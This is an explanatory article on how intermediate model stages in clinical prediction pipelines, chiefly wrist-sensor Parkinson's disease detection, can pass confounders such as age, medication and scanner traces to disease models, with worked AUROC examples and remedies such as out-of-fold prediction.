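# Shortcut learning through intermediate model stages in clinical prediction pipelines

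## What is an intermediate stage, and what counts as a shortcut?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a disease. Raw data such as a week of wrist-sensor readings, a brain scan or a recorded conversation is large and noisy, so many developers first run another model that reduces it to something smaller, such as the hours spent walking, the outline of the brain or a transcript. A second model then predicts the disease from that output. A chain in which the output of one model or algorithm is the input of the next is called a pipeline. The upstream model, or intermediate stage, is whatever transforms the patient's data before it reaches the model that predicts the disease, which is called the downstream model.

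Patients and healthy people in a study usually differ in more than the disease. The patients may be older, take medicines or come from another hospital, and a model can score well by detecting those differences. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the study data for reasons that will not hold where the model will be used. Single models use shortcuts too, but shortcuts are harder to notice in a pipeline because the intermediate stage's output can look like a valid medical measurement while reflecting a difference in age or equipment.

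### From the wrist to a diagnosis

Parkinson's disease is a progressive brain disease that slows movement, and much of the damage occurs before diagnosis. *Wearable movement-tracking data identify Parkinson's disease years before clinical diagnosis* (Schalkamp, Peall and colleagues, 2023) looked for early signs of it in UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British volunteers. Just over 100,000 of them had worn an accelerometer on the wrist for seven days. It recorded acceleration 100 times a second along three axes, which comes to about 180 million numbers per person. We call these raw data X.

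A pretrained random forest, a vote among many decision trees, then labelled what each person was doing. *Wearable Movement-Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection* (Kahl, Schalkamp and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of the same chain, run on new groups of people. The software cuts the week into 30-second pieces and labels each one as sleep, sitting, light activity, or moderate to vigorous activity, or as "imputed" if the software filled it in. The labels and the acceleration are then used to calculate 81 summary variables, such as the longest run of sedentary hours in a day. These variables are the upstream output, Z. The downstream model is a Lasso logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight, sets many of the weights to zero and converts the weighted sum into a probability of the diagnosis, Y.

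In symbols, Z = g(X) and the prediction is f(Z), where g is the activity classifier and f is the disease model, which never receives X. In Schalkamp and colleagues' work, the variable f selected most consistently was mean acceleration during periods labelled as light activity. Its value depends on both how a person moves and which half-minutes g labels "light".

An upstream stage can be a set of fixed rules instead of a learned model. *Detecting Parkinson's Disease from Wrist-Worn Accelerometry in the U.K. Biobank* (Williamson, Telfer and colleagues, 2021) used fixed thresholds to detect walking. A stretch counted as walking if the variation in acceleration stayed above a set level for 30 seconds, apart from short gaps, and the arm swung at a plausible rhythm. A stage's output can also depend on more than the sensor data. *Daily-Life Walking Speed, Quality and Quantity Derived from a Wrist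 Motion Sensor* (Chan, Lord and Brodie, 2024) sorts four-second windows into types of activity, then estimates walking speed from the acceleration and the wearer's sex and height. A disease model that uses this estimate therefore also receives some information about sex.

### What the usual score measures

Developers fit a model on one part of a study, the training data, and measure its performance on people they have set aside, the held-out or test data. They usually make the split at random. The common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control:

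AUROC = P( f(Z of a patient) > f(Z of a control) ), with ties counting as half.

An area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so anything that tends to place patients above controls will raise it, whether or not it is related to the disease.

Age can predict a diagnosis better than a gait measurement does. *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson's disease diagnosis* (Pelicioni, Waller and colleagues, 2026) compared UK Biobank participants who were diagnosed within 40 months of wearing the sensor with participants who had no diagnosis. The future patients were 68.3 years old on average (standard deviation 5.6) and the controls 61.8 (7.8). If both sets of ages are normally distributed, a model that used only age would have an AUROC of about 0.75. The same calculation for usual walking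 speed gives about 0.63.

Age, written A, is a confounder here. A confounder is related to both the model's input and the diagnosis but is not an effect of the disease. Age probably influenced the results of Schalkamp and colleagues. When they predicted the time to diagnosis from accelerometer features, a version of the AUROC suited to that task was 0.86 against all unaffected controls and 0.74 against controls matched to the patients' mix of ages and sexes. Age and sex may not explain the whole gap, because the matched comparison also used far fewer controls, and the researchers warn that scores of this type can be too optimistic when patients are rare.

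Confounders can hide a difference as well as create one. In the data of Chan and colleagues, women's maximal walking speed was about 8 centimetres per second below men's, and men made up three quarters of the future patients in the under-40-month group but less than half of the controls. The sex ratio alone should therefore have made the patients about 2.5 centimetres per second faster than the controls, while their greater age should have made them a little over 1 centimetre per second slower. They were 4.9 centimetres per second slower, so the raw gap probably understates the disease's effect on walking speed.

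### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "shortcut" to deep learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using it to group failures that researchers had been reporting under many names. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard test data but fail under other conditions. They demonstrated this with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same sort very well but did no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shapes.

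Their medical example is a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still do not agree on a formal definition. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes shortcuts as correlations or confounding factors that predict the label in training but have no causal relation to the task. This description gives the same answer as the test of Geirhos and colleagues for a metal token, but may give a different one for age. Parkinson's disease does not make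 anyone older, yet age may keep predicting it in every population where the model is used. Like the test of Geirhos and colleagues, the definition given at the start depends on whether the relation will hold in use.

### Three reasons for a change in walking

A difference between patients and controls is disease signal, rather than a shortcut, if the disease itself produces it. Telling the two apart requires asking how the difference got into the data. Simple causal diagrams, in which each arrow means "affects", help answer that question.

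**The disease** can affect Z through the path Parkinson's disease → slower walking → X → Z. In the study by Pelicioni and colleagues, the controls, who had no diagnosis, walked at a usual speed of 114.5 centimetres per second. People within 40 months of a diagnosis walked at 110.3 and those who already had one at 109.5, and both differences remained after adjustment for age and sex. The strength of the signal varies by stage, and people 61 to 80 months from diagnosis walked at 114.7, no slower than the controls.

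Age is a **confounder** because it affects both walking speed (age → slower walking → X → Z) and the risk of Parkinson's disease (age → Parkinson's disease → Y). In the normative data of Chan and colleagues, mean maximal walking speed is 1.52 metres per second at ages 45 to 54 and 1.45 at ages 75 to 79. Even if Parkinson's disease had no effect on walking, slow walking would still predict it in a study whose patients were older than its controls.

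**Care.** The path is Parkinson's disease → diagnosis → medication → changed walking → X → Z. In *Changes in Gait Speed Vary Widely after the Use of Antiparkinson Medication*, Rosenfeldt, Lopez-Lennon and colleagues (2025) had 250 patients do a six-minute walk on and off their medication, on separate days and in random order. Mean speed rose from 1.33 to 1.40 metres per second on medication, although 52% of the patients had no meaningful gain. The difference was similar in daily life. *Comparison of Laboratory and Daily-Life Gait Speed Assessment* gives median speeds at home of 0.83 metres per second on medication and 0.77 off it, among 27 patients.

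Medication of this kind makes patients look more like controls, but other traces of care make them look less alike. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies a classifier for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). Every positive case in its training data contained a chest drain, so detecting the drain was enough to get the answer. Similarly, if a hospital uses a bedside scanner for patients too ill to move, the look of that scanner's images can show that staff already considered the patient too ill to move. But if a hospital with an unusual scanner just happens to have supplied most of the patients in a study, the scanner belongs in the confounder diagram, with the hospital as A.

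The disease leads to treatment through diagnosis, so treatment is not strictly a confounder, and matching patients and controls on age and sex does not remove its effect. Whether treatment matters depends partly on the feature. Schalkamp and colleagues found no significant effect of treatment on average acceleration among people with a diagnosis, whereas Pelicioni and colleagues suggest that treatment explains why people took more steps after diagnosis than shortly before it.

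### One feature, several verdicts

Walking speed fits all three diagrams. A 75-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease walks at a speed that reflects her age, her illness and her medication, and each can change it by several centimetres per second. The upstream model outputs a single speed, and the downstream model cannot determine from that number alone how much each cause contributed.

Even a complete breakdown would not settle which part is a shortcut, since that depends on the job.

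| Purpose of the model | Slowing from the disease | Slowing from age | Change from medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding undiagnosed Parkinson's disease among adults of all ages | Disease signal | Useful, if risk rises with age in the same way there | Shortcut |
| Picking out undiagnosed patients among people of the same age | Disease signal | Shortcut, if learned from a study with older patients | Shortcut |
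| Following treatment in people with a diagnosis | Disease signal | Nuisance | The effect of interest |

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, also accept that a model that uses age may be drawing on something informative, since older adults are generally at greater risk of pneumonia. They are concerned instead about correlations that may not hold elsewhere, such as a link between heart failure and pacemakers that results from clinical protocols. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) goes further, arguing that when groups differ for biological reasons, developers may sometimes be right to encourage a model to use group membership.

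A formal criterion does not remove the need for this judgement. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, split an image into a part that the disease causes and a part that encodes group membership, such as age or sex. They call a dataset unbiased if the group part adds nothing once the disease part is known:

p(Y | disease part) = p(Y | disease part, group part).

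A disease that is more common in old age can violate this, as can a hospital that labels its scans carelessly. Jones and Glocker leave domain experts to decide which causal paths a model may use. The choice is hard when one variable sits on several paths. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that scanner and hospital can be associated with image artefacts and also with real differences in severity or referral, so forcing a model to ignore them may remove a shortcut, a legitimate effect or both.

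### Why held-out data cannot decide

Suppose that 60 of 100 patients and 30 of 100 controls in a study walk slowly. A model that predicts disease from slow walking alone has an AUROC of 0.65. The disease may have slowed some of the patients, with age playing no part. Alternatively, the disease may have no effect on walking. In that case, all of the old participants and none of the others walk slowly, and the study happened to recruit twice as many old patients as old controls. A random split gives the test data about the same proportions as the training data, so the held-out AUROC is about 0.65 under either explanation.

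Suppose the model is then used in a clinic where everybody is old. If the disease caused the slow walking, and slows old people as much as it slows others, the AUROC stays at 0.65. If age caused it, everyone in the clinic walks slowly and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

A larger study would only estimate the 0.65 more precisely. Jones and Glocker state that, in general, opposing causal models can fit any training dataset equally well. They add that even a "perfect" model, with no errors on held-out data of the same kind, would reproduce any bias in the dataset. If the study recorded age, researchers can at least compare people of the same age. They cannot do that for an unrecorded cause, such as the reason a patient went to one scanner rather than another.

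Testing on data from elsewhere is more informative, but a drop in performance does not by itself identify the cause. Kahl and colleagues took five of the published Parkinson's models, all trained on patients and controls matched for age and sex, and applied them to a German and a British group. The AUROC was 0.72 in UK Biobank, 0.59 in the German group and 0.62 in the British group, though the difference between UK Biobank and the British group was not statistically significant. The lower values may reflect differences between the patients rather than reliance on some peculiarity of UK Biobank. The people counted as patients in the new groups had a sleep disorder that usually leads to Parkinson's disease or a related dementia, while those in UK Biobank had a diagnosis recorded at least two years after they wore the sensor.

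The diagnosis dates in those records are unreliable. Zolfaghari, Kouchache and colleagues (2025) checked 786 UK Biobank participants who had both a self-reported diagnosis and one in their health records. In 97% of cases the self-reported date was earlier than the recorded one, typically by five to seven years. Some of the supposedly future patients may therefore have already been diagnosed, and perhaps medicated, when they put the sensor on. Kahl and colleagues think the models may have detected early clinical disease, which would be a real disease signal but from a later stage than the one they were meant to find. Five of the 81 input variables were also missing in the new groups. The lower scores are compatible with a shortcut, but similar scores would be expected without one.

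## How can an upstream model put a shortcut in front of the disease model?

In a pipeline, the disease model f works only with Z, the upstream output, and the upstream stage g usually works only with the raw data X. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what such a chain can do:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

The mutual information I(Y;X) measures, in bits, how much the raw data X reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis Y for someone with unlimited ability to analyse them. If half of the people in a study are patients, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit per person. A stage that calculates Z from X alone can keep or lose information about the diagnosis, but it cannot add any. This is true of fixed rules, neural networks and randomised procedures.

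The same limit, I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;X), applies to a confounder A such as age, so any information Z contains about a person's age was already in X. A pipeline can still be riskier than a single model trained on the raw data, because disease models cannot extract everything their input contains.

### Making information easier to use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power anyone could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. In practice only the plain text is of any use. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of models that someone could actually run:

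I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average error, measured as log loss, that any model in V achieves when it predicts Y with no input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X as input. If V contains every possible model, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. If V is a smaller family, processing the data can increase the difference, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully explains that processing makes existing information more usable but creates none, so the inequality still holds.

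The wrist-sensor pipeline shows how large the difference can be. Let V be the set of logistic regressions, which give each input a fixed weight. The 180 million raw readings contain the rhythm of a person's walking, but everyone's steps fall at different moments, so no fixed set of weights on single readings will pick it out. Once an activity classifier has found the walking and another program has summarised it, a logistic regression may need only one weight to use the rhythm. The processing also makes anything else the summaries reflect easier to use, including age and the type of sensor.

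A model's reliance on a feature also depends on how easy the feature is to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. The experiments used artificial datasets with two features, one of which was made more available, for instance by increasing its scale. In one experiment, the more available feature agreed with the label 85% of the time and was 64 times larger in scale than the other feature, which agreed 90% of the time. Neural networks relied on the more available feature more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Predictivity and availability are not fully independent, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured higher availability for a shortcut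 that correlated more strongly with the true label.

Linear models showed little of this bias in experiments by Hermann and colleagues. A Lasso regression like the one in the Parkinson's studies may therefore be less likely to favor an easy feature over a better one. However, it depends more on the upstream stage, because it can only use information that stage has put into a roughly linear form.

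A stage may also keep information that developers expect it to discard. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) scores each recorded attribute in a dataset on its association with the label (utility) and on how well a model can recover it from the data (detectability). An attribute needs both to become a shortcut. The paper applies this method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, all first resized and cropped to the same dimensions. The original image height still had a detectability of 0.887, compared with 0.112 for the patient's age. Image height has no medical meaning, but it can identify the camera or the clinic. The paper estimates that in the worst case, a model relying on an attribute with the same utility as image height could lose about 0.2 in AUROC when the attribute's association with the label disappears.

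A single check cannot prove that an attribute is gone from a model's features. Xu and colleagues examined features trained so that one type of neural network could not recover a sensitive attribute, such as sex. Other types often still could. Similarly, a larger disease model may be able to identify the hospital from an upstream stage's output even when a small test model cannot.

### Two exceptions to the limit

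The inequality assumes that Z depends on the diagnosis only through X. That assumption fails if the stage also receives metadata, meaning recorded facts about the patient or the equipment. The walking-speed estimate of Chan and colleagues, with its terms for height and sex, is an example. If M stands for the metadata, then Z = g(X, M) and the limit becomes

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X,M).

If a study has more men among its patients than among its controls, an upstream formula with a term for sex can pass this imbalance to the disease model, even if the acceleration data contain no trace of sex. The formula's output, Z, can then predict the diagnosis better than the sensor data could. Developers who deliberately left sex out of the disease model may not notice that the model still receives information about it through Z.

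It also fails if the developers train the stage on patients' diagnoses and then give the disease model the stage's outputs for those same patients. The stage's parameters depend partly on those patients' values of Y, which creates a path from Y to Z that bypasses X. This path does not exist for a new patient. The final part of this section explains what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

### Errors that differ between groups

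An upstream model can make more errors, or different ones, in one group of people than in another. This is called differential error, and it can turn a variable unrelated to the disease into one that predicts it.

Suppose everyone in a study walks for exactly 60 minutes a day. A detector finds 90% of ordinary walking but only 60% of shuffling, so it reports 54 minutes for an ordinary walker and 36 for a shuffler. The disease does not affect walking, but half of the cases shuffle, compared with only 10% of the controls, perhaps because the cases wore the sensor in hospital, in loose slippers.

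The disease model treats fewer detected minutes as a sign of disease. If we pick a case and a control at random, there are three possible results:

- The case has fewer minutes, which requires a shuffling case and an ordinary control: 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of pairs.
- They have the same number, because both shuffle or neither does: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50% of pairs.
- The case has more minutes: 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of pairs.

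Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. In general, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' shuffling rates.

| Situation | Minutes for cases | Minutes for controls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole study, detector | 54 for half, 36 for half | 54 for 90%, 36 for 10% | 0.70 |
| Ordinary walkers only, detector | 54 | 54 | 0.50 |
| Shufflers only, detector | 36 | 36 | 0.50 |
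| Whole study, walking labelled by hand | 60 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Clinic where 40% of both groups shuffle, detector | 54 for 60%, 36 for 40% | 54 for 60%, 36 for 40% | 0.50 |

If the study has equal numbers of cases and controls, the detected minutes carry about 0.15 bits of information about the diagnosis, while the true minutes carry none. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the detector's input, the acceleration signal, already contained the shuffling. The detector converted a difference in how people walk into an apparent difference in how much they walk. A doctor who read the output would wrongly conclude that patients with this disease are less active.

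However, if the disease causes the shuffling, as Parkinson's disease often does, the detected minutes are a mislabeled signal of the disease. They might predict well in a new clinic, but the explanation would still be wrong, and an update to the detector could remove the signal.

A more accurate detector does not automatically solve the problem. One that found 99% of ordinary walking and 98% of shuffling would report 59.4 and 58.8 minutes, and the AUROC would remain 0.70 because it depends only on the ranking. People actually walk for different lengths of time, however, and this variation hides small errors. If true walking time followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the original detector would give an AUROC of about 0.65 and the better one about 0.50. The shortcut's effect therefore depends on how large the difference in error between ordinary walking and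 shuffling is compared with the natural spread of walking time.

The detection rates in this example are realistic. *Using Mobile Phones for Activity Recognition in Parkinson's Patients* (Albert, Toledo and colleagues, 2012) tested a classifier trained on healthy people. It recognised 99% of the walking clips from other healthy people but 60% of those from Parkinson's patients, who were also much older.

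Imaging has similar problems. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) lists studies in which models that outline organs or lesions were more accurate for some groups of patients than others, including one that did better on white people, the majority of its training set. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found age-related bias in the automated tumour outlines of a breast cancer dataset, and showed that models trained on biased outlines learn the bias and can amplify it.

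### Filtering out recordings and patients

Many pipelines include a quality check that rejects blurred images or recordings with too much movement. The disease model then trains only on what passes. Even if every rejection is correct, the people who remain may differ from those who enrolled.

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, describe selection with an indicator S, which is 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. The model learns only from people with S = 1 but must work on the whole target population. Their main example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which learned from data from three healthcare systems and later drew criticism for performing poorly elsewhere. That selection happened before modelling began. A quality filter selects again inside the pipeline, and a description of the recruited patients will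 not show this second selection.

A filter can create an association that was absent from the original study. For example, a study might have 100 cases and 100 controls, with 50 old people in each group, so age does not predict the disease. The filter keeps 90% of the young people in both groups and 80% of the old controls, but only 40% of the old cases, because being both old and ill makes it hard to sit still. That leaves 45 young and 20 old cases, and 45 young and 40 old controls, so youth now predicts the disease with an AUROC of 0.58. If the filter had rejected the same share of old people in both groups, age would have stayed balanced. The association does not hold in a clinic where staff repeat failed recordings until they succeed.

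Nebel, Lidstone and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for motion in resting-state fMRI*, studied brain scans of 173 autistic and 372 typically developing children aged 8 to 13. The scans record brain activity at rest, which researchers use to estimate how strongly different regions are connected. A lenient limit on head movement excluded 28.5% of the autistic children and 16.1% of the typically developing children. A strict limit excluded 81.0% and 60.1%, respectively. The autistic children who remained tended to be older, with milder social difficulties, better motor control and higher intellectual ability.

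Removing the filter would not be a good solution, because a model could then detect autism from head movement. *Autistic vs. Control Differences in MRI Scan Quality Across ABIDE-II Sites* covers 1,277 people at 14 sites and found much more head movement in autistic participants, even after adjustment for age, sex, IQ and site. Head movement also strengthens the apparent connections between nearby brain regions and weakens those between distant ones, the same pattern that one theory attributes to autism. With the filter, however, the model learns only from the autistic children who kept still enough, and they may resemble the controls more closely than the excluded children do. Repeating the analysis with several movement limits can show how much the results depend on the limit chosen, and *Pregistered movie-fMRI analyses reveal altered visual feature encoding in autism in pSTS* uses three.

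Learned quality models also select which people are included. Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, ran four deep-learning programs on 203,493 photographs of the retina to decide which were good enough to use. The share of usable images was 80 to 90% among people under 40 and 40.8% in the oldest group. Most of these rejections were probably justified, because old eyes are harder to photograph and the scores of three of the programs agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 100 images. In UK Biobank, 6% of participants had unusable retinal photographs, which *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* attributes partly to clouding in the eye and small pupils. These participants appeared to be at higher risk of health problems. A disease model trained on the usable images would therefore have few training examples from the people most likely to need it.

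Reweighting the people who remain can correct for selection if researchers know what caused it. Liu and colleagues weight each person by how common their characteristics are in the target population compared with the selected data, and calculate a worst-case bound when they can observe only some of the causes in the target population. Both methods require that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being selected. A strict filter may remove everyone in the most severely affected group, and reweighting can't correct for their absence.

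Some pipelines keep the rejected cases and mark the value as missing, which avoids losing patients but makes the mark an input to the disease model. In intensive-care records, Drenkow and colleagues found that many of the most detectable potential shortcuts were indicators of missing values, such as one marking an absent temperature reading. Whether staff took a measurement can reflect a hospital's routine as much as the patient's condition.

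### Losing the disease and keeping the confounder

An upstream model can encourage a shortcut even if it processes every group the same way. If its output obscures the signs of disease but preserves the signs of age, age becomes the best remaining predictor.

Suppose a detailed gait measurement separates cases from controls with an AUROC of 0.80, and age alone gives 0.66. If the two are independent and normally distributed within each group, the best combination gives 0.83. An upstream stage then replaces the gait measurement with a crude summary that has the same group averages but three times the spread. The gait AUROC falls to 0.61, and the best combination gives 0.69. The total information has gone down, as the data-processing inequality requires, but a larger share of what remains comes from age.

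In a clinic where patients and controls have the same ages, the model built on the detailed measurement has a score of 0.78 (a loss of 0.05), while the model built on the crude summary has a score of 0.56 (a loss of 0.13). Both models were the best possible for the data they received, so training the disease model better on the same study would not have helped.

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, analyse this effect in linear regression. In their set-up a true feature z fully determines the outcome, but the model receives only z plus random noise, together with each person's group. Without noise, the model gives group membership no weight. With noise, it starts to use it. In the simplest case, where the outcome equals z and both groups have the same variance v around their averages, the weights are:

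- weight on the noisy feature = v / (v + n)
- weight on group membership = n / (v + n) × (difference between the group averages)

where n is the variance of the noise. If n equals v, the model gives half the weight to the feature and uses half of the difference between the groups. Khani and Liang treat an omitted feature as one with infinite noise, in which case the model uses the whole difference. A stage that reduces a week of wrist movement to daily totals of walking and sitting omits the rhythm of a tremor in this sense. The effect occurs with unlimited data and with the same amount of noise for everybody.

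Even a stage meant to remove a confounder, such as a regression that subtracts the effect of age from every feature, can also remove information about the disease.

If the upstream stage is itself a trained network, correcting the disease model later may not repair the damage. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, consider a network that learns features from data containing a real ("core") signal and a shortcut, each with its own noise. In their model, the best solution for the training data gives the core signal this share of the weight:

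α = (shortcut noise variance) / (core noise variance + shortcut noise variance).

If the core signal has four times the noise variance of the shortcut, its share is only 0.2. Suppose developers then keep the features and retrain only the final layer on data where the shortcut no longer works. To recover the core signal, the final layer has to amplify features that contain little of it, which also amplifies the noise from the shortcut. Ye and colleagues prove that the resulting error can be far above the minimum when the core signal is noisier than the shortcut. The proof covers simple linear networks with unlimited data, but their experiments on images followed the same pattern, and when the core signal was noisier, training left the features worse than they were at the start. This situation may be common in medicine, because signs of disease are often noisy while a scanner leaves much the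 same trace on every image.

### Scores that carry more than their names

Many upstream models first calculate a score between 0 and 1 for each category and then round it to a yes or no. Developers often pass on the unrounded score because it reflects uncertainty, but it can also reflect differences within a category. For example, a walking detector might give a score of 0.95 for an ordinary stride and 0.65 for a shuffle. With a threshold of 0.5, both count as walking, but the disease model could use the unrounded scores to distinguish them.

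*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with points on a plane. The upstream model predicts a named concept, and a downstream model predicts the target from the concept alone. The points form four clusters, at heights of roughly −2, −1, 1 and 2. The two lower clusters lack the concept and the two upper ones have it. From the bottom up, the clusters' target classes are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Knowing whether a point has the concept therefore doesn't help predict its target.

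The downstream model was right 50% of the time with yes-or-no concept labels, which is chance, and 86% of the time with graded scores. The score rises with a point's distance above the line that separates the concept classes, so the four clusters fall in order along the scale, and the downstream model can learn which ranges of scores belong to which target. This is information leakage, because the developers meant the stage to pass on only the concept.

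The leakage obeys the data-processing inequality at each step. The category is a function of the score, and the score is a function of the raw data:

I(Y; category) ≤ I(Y; score) ≤ I(Y; X).

The inequality does not show whether the extra information comes from the disease or from a confounder. In a clinical pipeline, either could explain a higher AUROC with graded scores.

Rounding removed the leak in this experiment, but it also removes real uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built another dataset in which points of one target class lie where the concept is impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept is a legitimate clue. With rounded labels, accuracy on this dataset was 52%. They then ran the upstream model many times with random parts of the network switched off, rounded each result and averaged the votes. This raised accuracy to 95%, while accuracy on the original four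 clusters stayed at chance. Averaging the unrounded scores instead gave 84% accuracy on the four clusters, so it did not stop the leak.

Rounding offers less protection when a pipeline adds up many rounded outputs. The walking detector in the earlier example labels each moment as walking or not walking, but the daily total can still take many values, and it revealed the shuffling.

### Predictions for the stage's own training patients

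Sometimes the upstream model predicts the diagnosis itself, or something close to it, and the disease model combines that prediction with other data. This is called stacking. It goes wrong if the upstream model makes its predictions for the same patients it trained on.

Suppose an upstream network has memorised the diagnosis of every training patient and learned nothing else. Its output is perfect for those patients, so the disease model learns to rely on it completely, even though the output is worthless for new patients. *A Robust Stacking Framework for Training Deep Graph Models* (2022) explains that even slight overfitting makes the upstream predictions track the labels more closely in training than in use.

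The test AUROC depends on when the developers split the data. If they trained the upstream network on the whole study and split the patients only afterwards, to train the disease model, the network has memorised the test patients too. The test AUROC will then be 1, and the developers won't see from it that the system fails. If they set the test patients aside before training either model, the AUROC will be 0.5, and they will know that the system fails, though perhaps not why.

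The remedy is out-of-fold prediction, which Sharmila and Tiwari (2026), in *A Leakage-Free Stacked Ensemble Method for Multiclass Classification*, set out for a system that classifies malicious software. The steps for a clinical pipeline are the same:

1. Divide the training patients into K groups, called folds.
2. For each fold, train a copy of the upstream model on all the other folds, and use it to make predictions for the patients in this one.
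3. Collect the predictions. Each now comes from a model that never had access to that patient's diagnosis. Train the disease model on them.
4. Retrain the upstream model on all the training patients, and use this version for new patients.

The test patients must stay outside the whole procedure. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) does this in a system that detects a malformed heart valve on ultrasound. An outer split sets aside the test cases, and an inner split produces the out-of-fold predictions on which the second model trains.

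All recordings of one person should also be in the same fold, since a model can learn to recognise individuals. When Albert and colleagues let clips from the same healthy person appear in both training and test data, their activity classifier was 96.1% accurate. It was 86.0% accurate when no one's clips appeared in both.

Out-of-fold prediction removes only the advantage the upstream model gets from having trained on a patient. A walking detector that misses 40% of shuffling will miss about 40% in held-out patients too, so the disease model will still receive about 54 and 36 minutes.

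## What does an activity classifier pass on to a disease predictor?

Activity recognition means working out from sensor data what a person is doing. A typical system, like the UK Biobank software described earlier, labels a recording one short window at a time. In the older design, a program first calculates features for each window, such as the average acceleration, its spread and the strength of different rhythms. Albert and colleagues, whose volunteers carried a phone in a front trouser pocket, calculated 178 features for every ten-second clip. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws boundaries between groups of examples, then sorted the clips into walking, standing, sitting, standing with the phone in hand, and not wearing the phone. Newer systems often use a neural network, which learns its own features from the raw acceleration.

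Both designs learn from windows that people have labelled, usually by watching video or by telling volunteers what to do. The classifier can only output labels from that training set, and its accuracy depends on how closely a new person's movements resemble those of the volunteers.

### What the disease model receives

A disease model can use the labels to choose which parts of a recording to analyse. Williamson and colleagues selected two kinds of segment from the UK Biobank recordings: walking and "low movement", meaning stretches of at least four minutes in which the wrist moved slightly. They measured how much acceleration varied during walking. For low movement, they measured how closely acceleration on the three axes varied together, which tremor, stiffness or slowness might alter. When they compared 202 people with a diagnosis code for Parkinson's disease with 178 controls of similar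 age, the walking measure had an AUROC of 0.66 and the low-movement measure 0.83.

Segmentation also shows how much of each activity there was. The number of walking segments per day had an AUROC of 0.66 alone, the same as the measure of how people walked, and the number of low-movement segments had 0.61. All four combined reached 0.85, so the counts added little to the low-movement measure. The counts were also less consistent between women and men. The walking count had an AUROC of 0.74 in women and 0.63 in men, while the combined score had 0.85 in both.

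The walking count may measure more than walking. The detection rules require a regular arm-swing rhythm, and Parkinson's disease reduces arm swing. A patient could therefore have a low count because they walk less or because they move their arm less while walking.

Pelicioni and colleagues used amounts and labels of this kind to study 73,413 UK Biobank participants, 314 of whom received a Parkinson's diagnosis after wearing the sensor. Those within 40 months of diagnosis took an average of 4,043 steps a day, compared with 6,370 for the controls. Based on normative data from Chan and colleagues, the groups' differences in age and sex would explain only about 600 steps of this 2,300-step gap. Pelicioni and colleagues suggest that early walking difficulties, apathy and depression may explain some of the rest. They lacked consistent information on pain, other illnesses and walking aids.

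The same study used labels for arm position during walking. The labels came from Watch Walk, a classifier that Chan and colleagues trained on data from 101 people without neurological impairment. The volunteers walked with their arms swinging, with their hands in their pockets, while pretending to text or make a call, and while carrying a shoulder bag or a briefcase. The classifier has no label for an arm that hardly swings because of disease, so it has to put such an arm into one of its existing categories.

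The activity classifier may have mislabelled signs of Parkinson's disease as everyday activities. It labelled 1.46% of walking by people within 40 months of diagnosis as done with the hands in front of the torso, compared with 0.59% for controls, and 7.87% as done with a shoulder bag, compared with 4.64%. Pelicioni and colleagues think a still arm may indicate phone use in healthy people but stiffness, slowness or reduced arm swing in people with Parkinson's disease. The same symptoms could explain the higher shoulder-bag figure.

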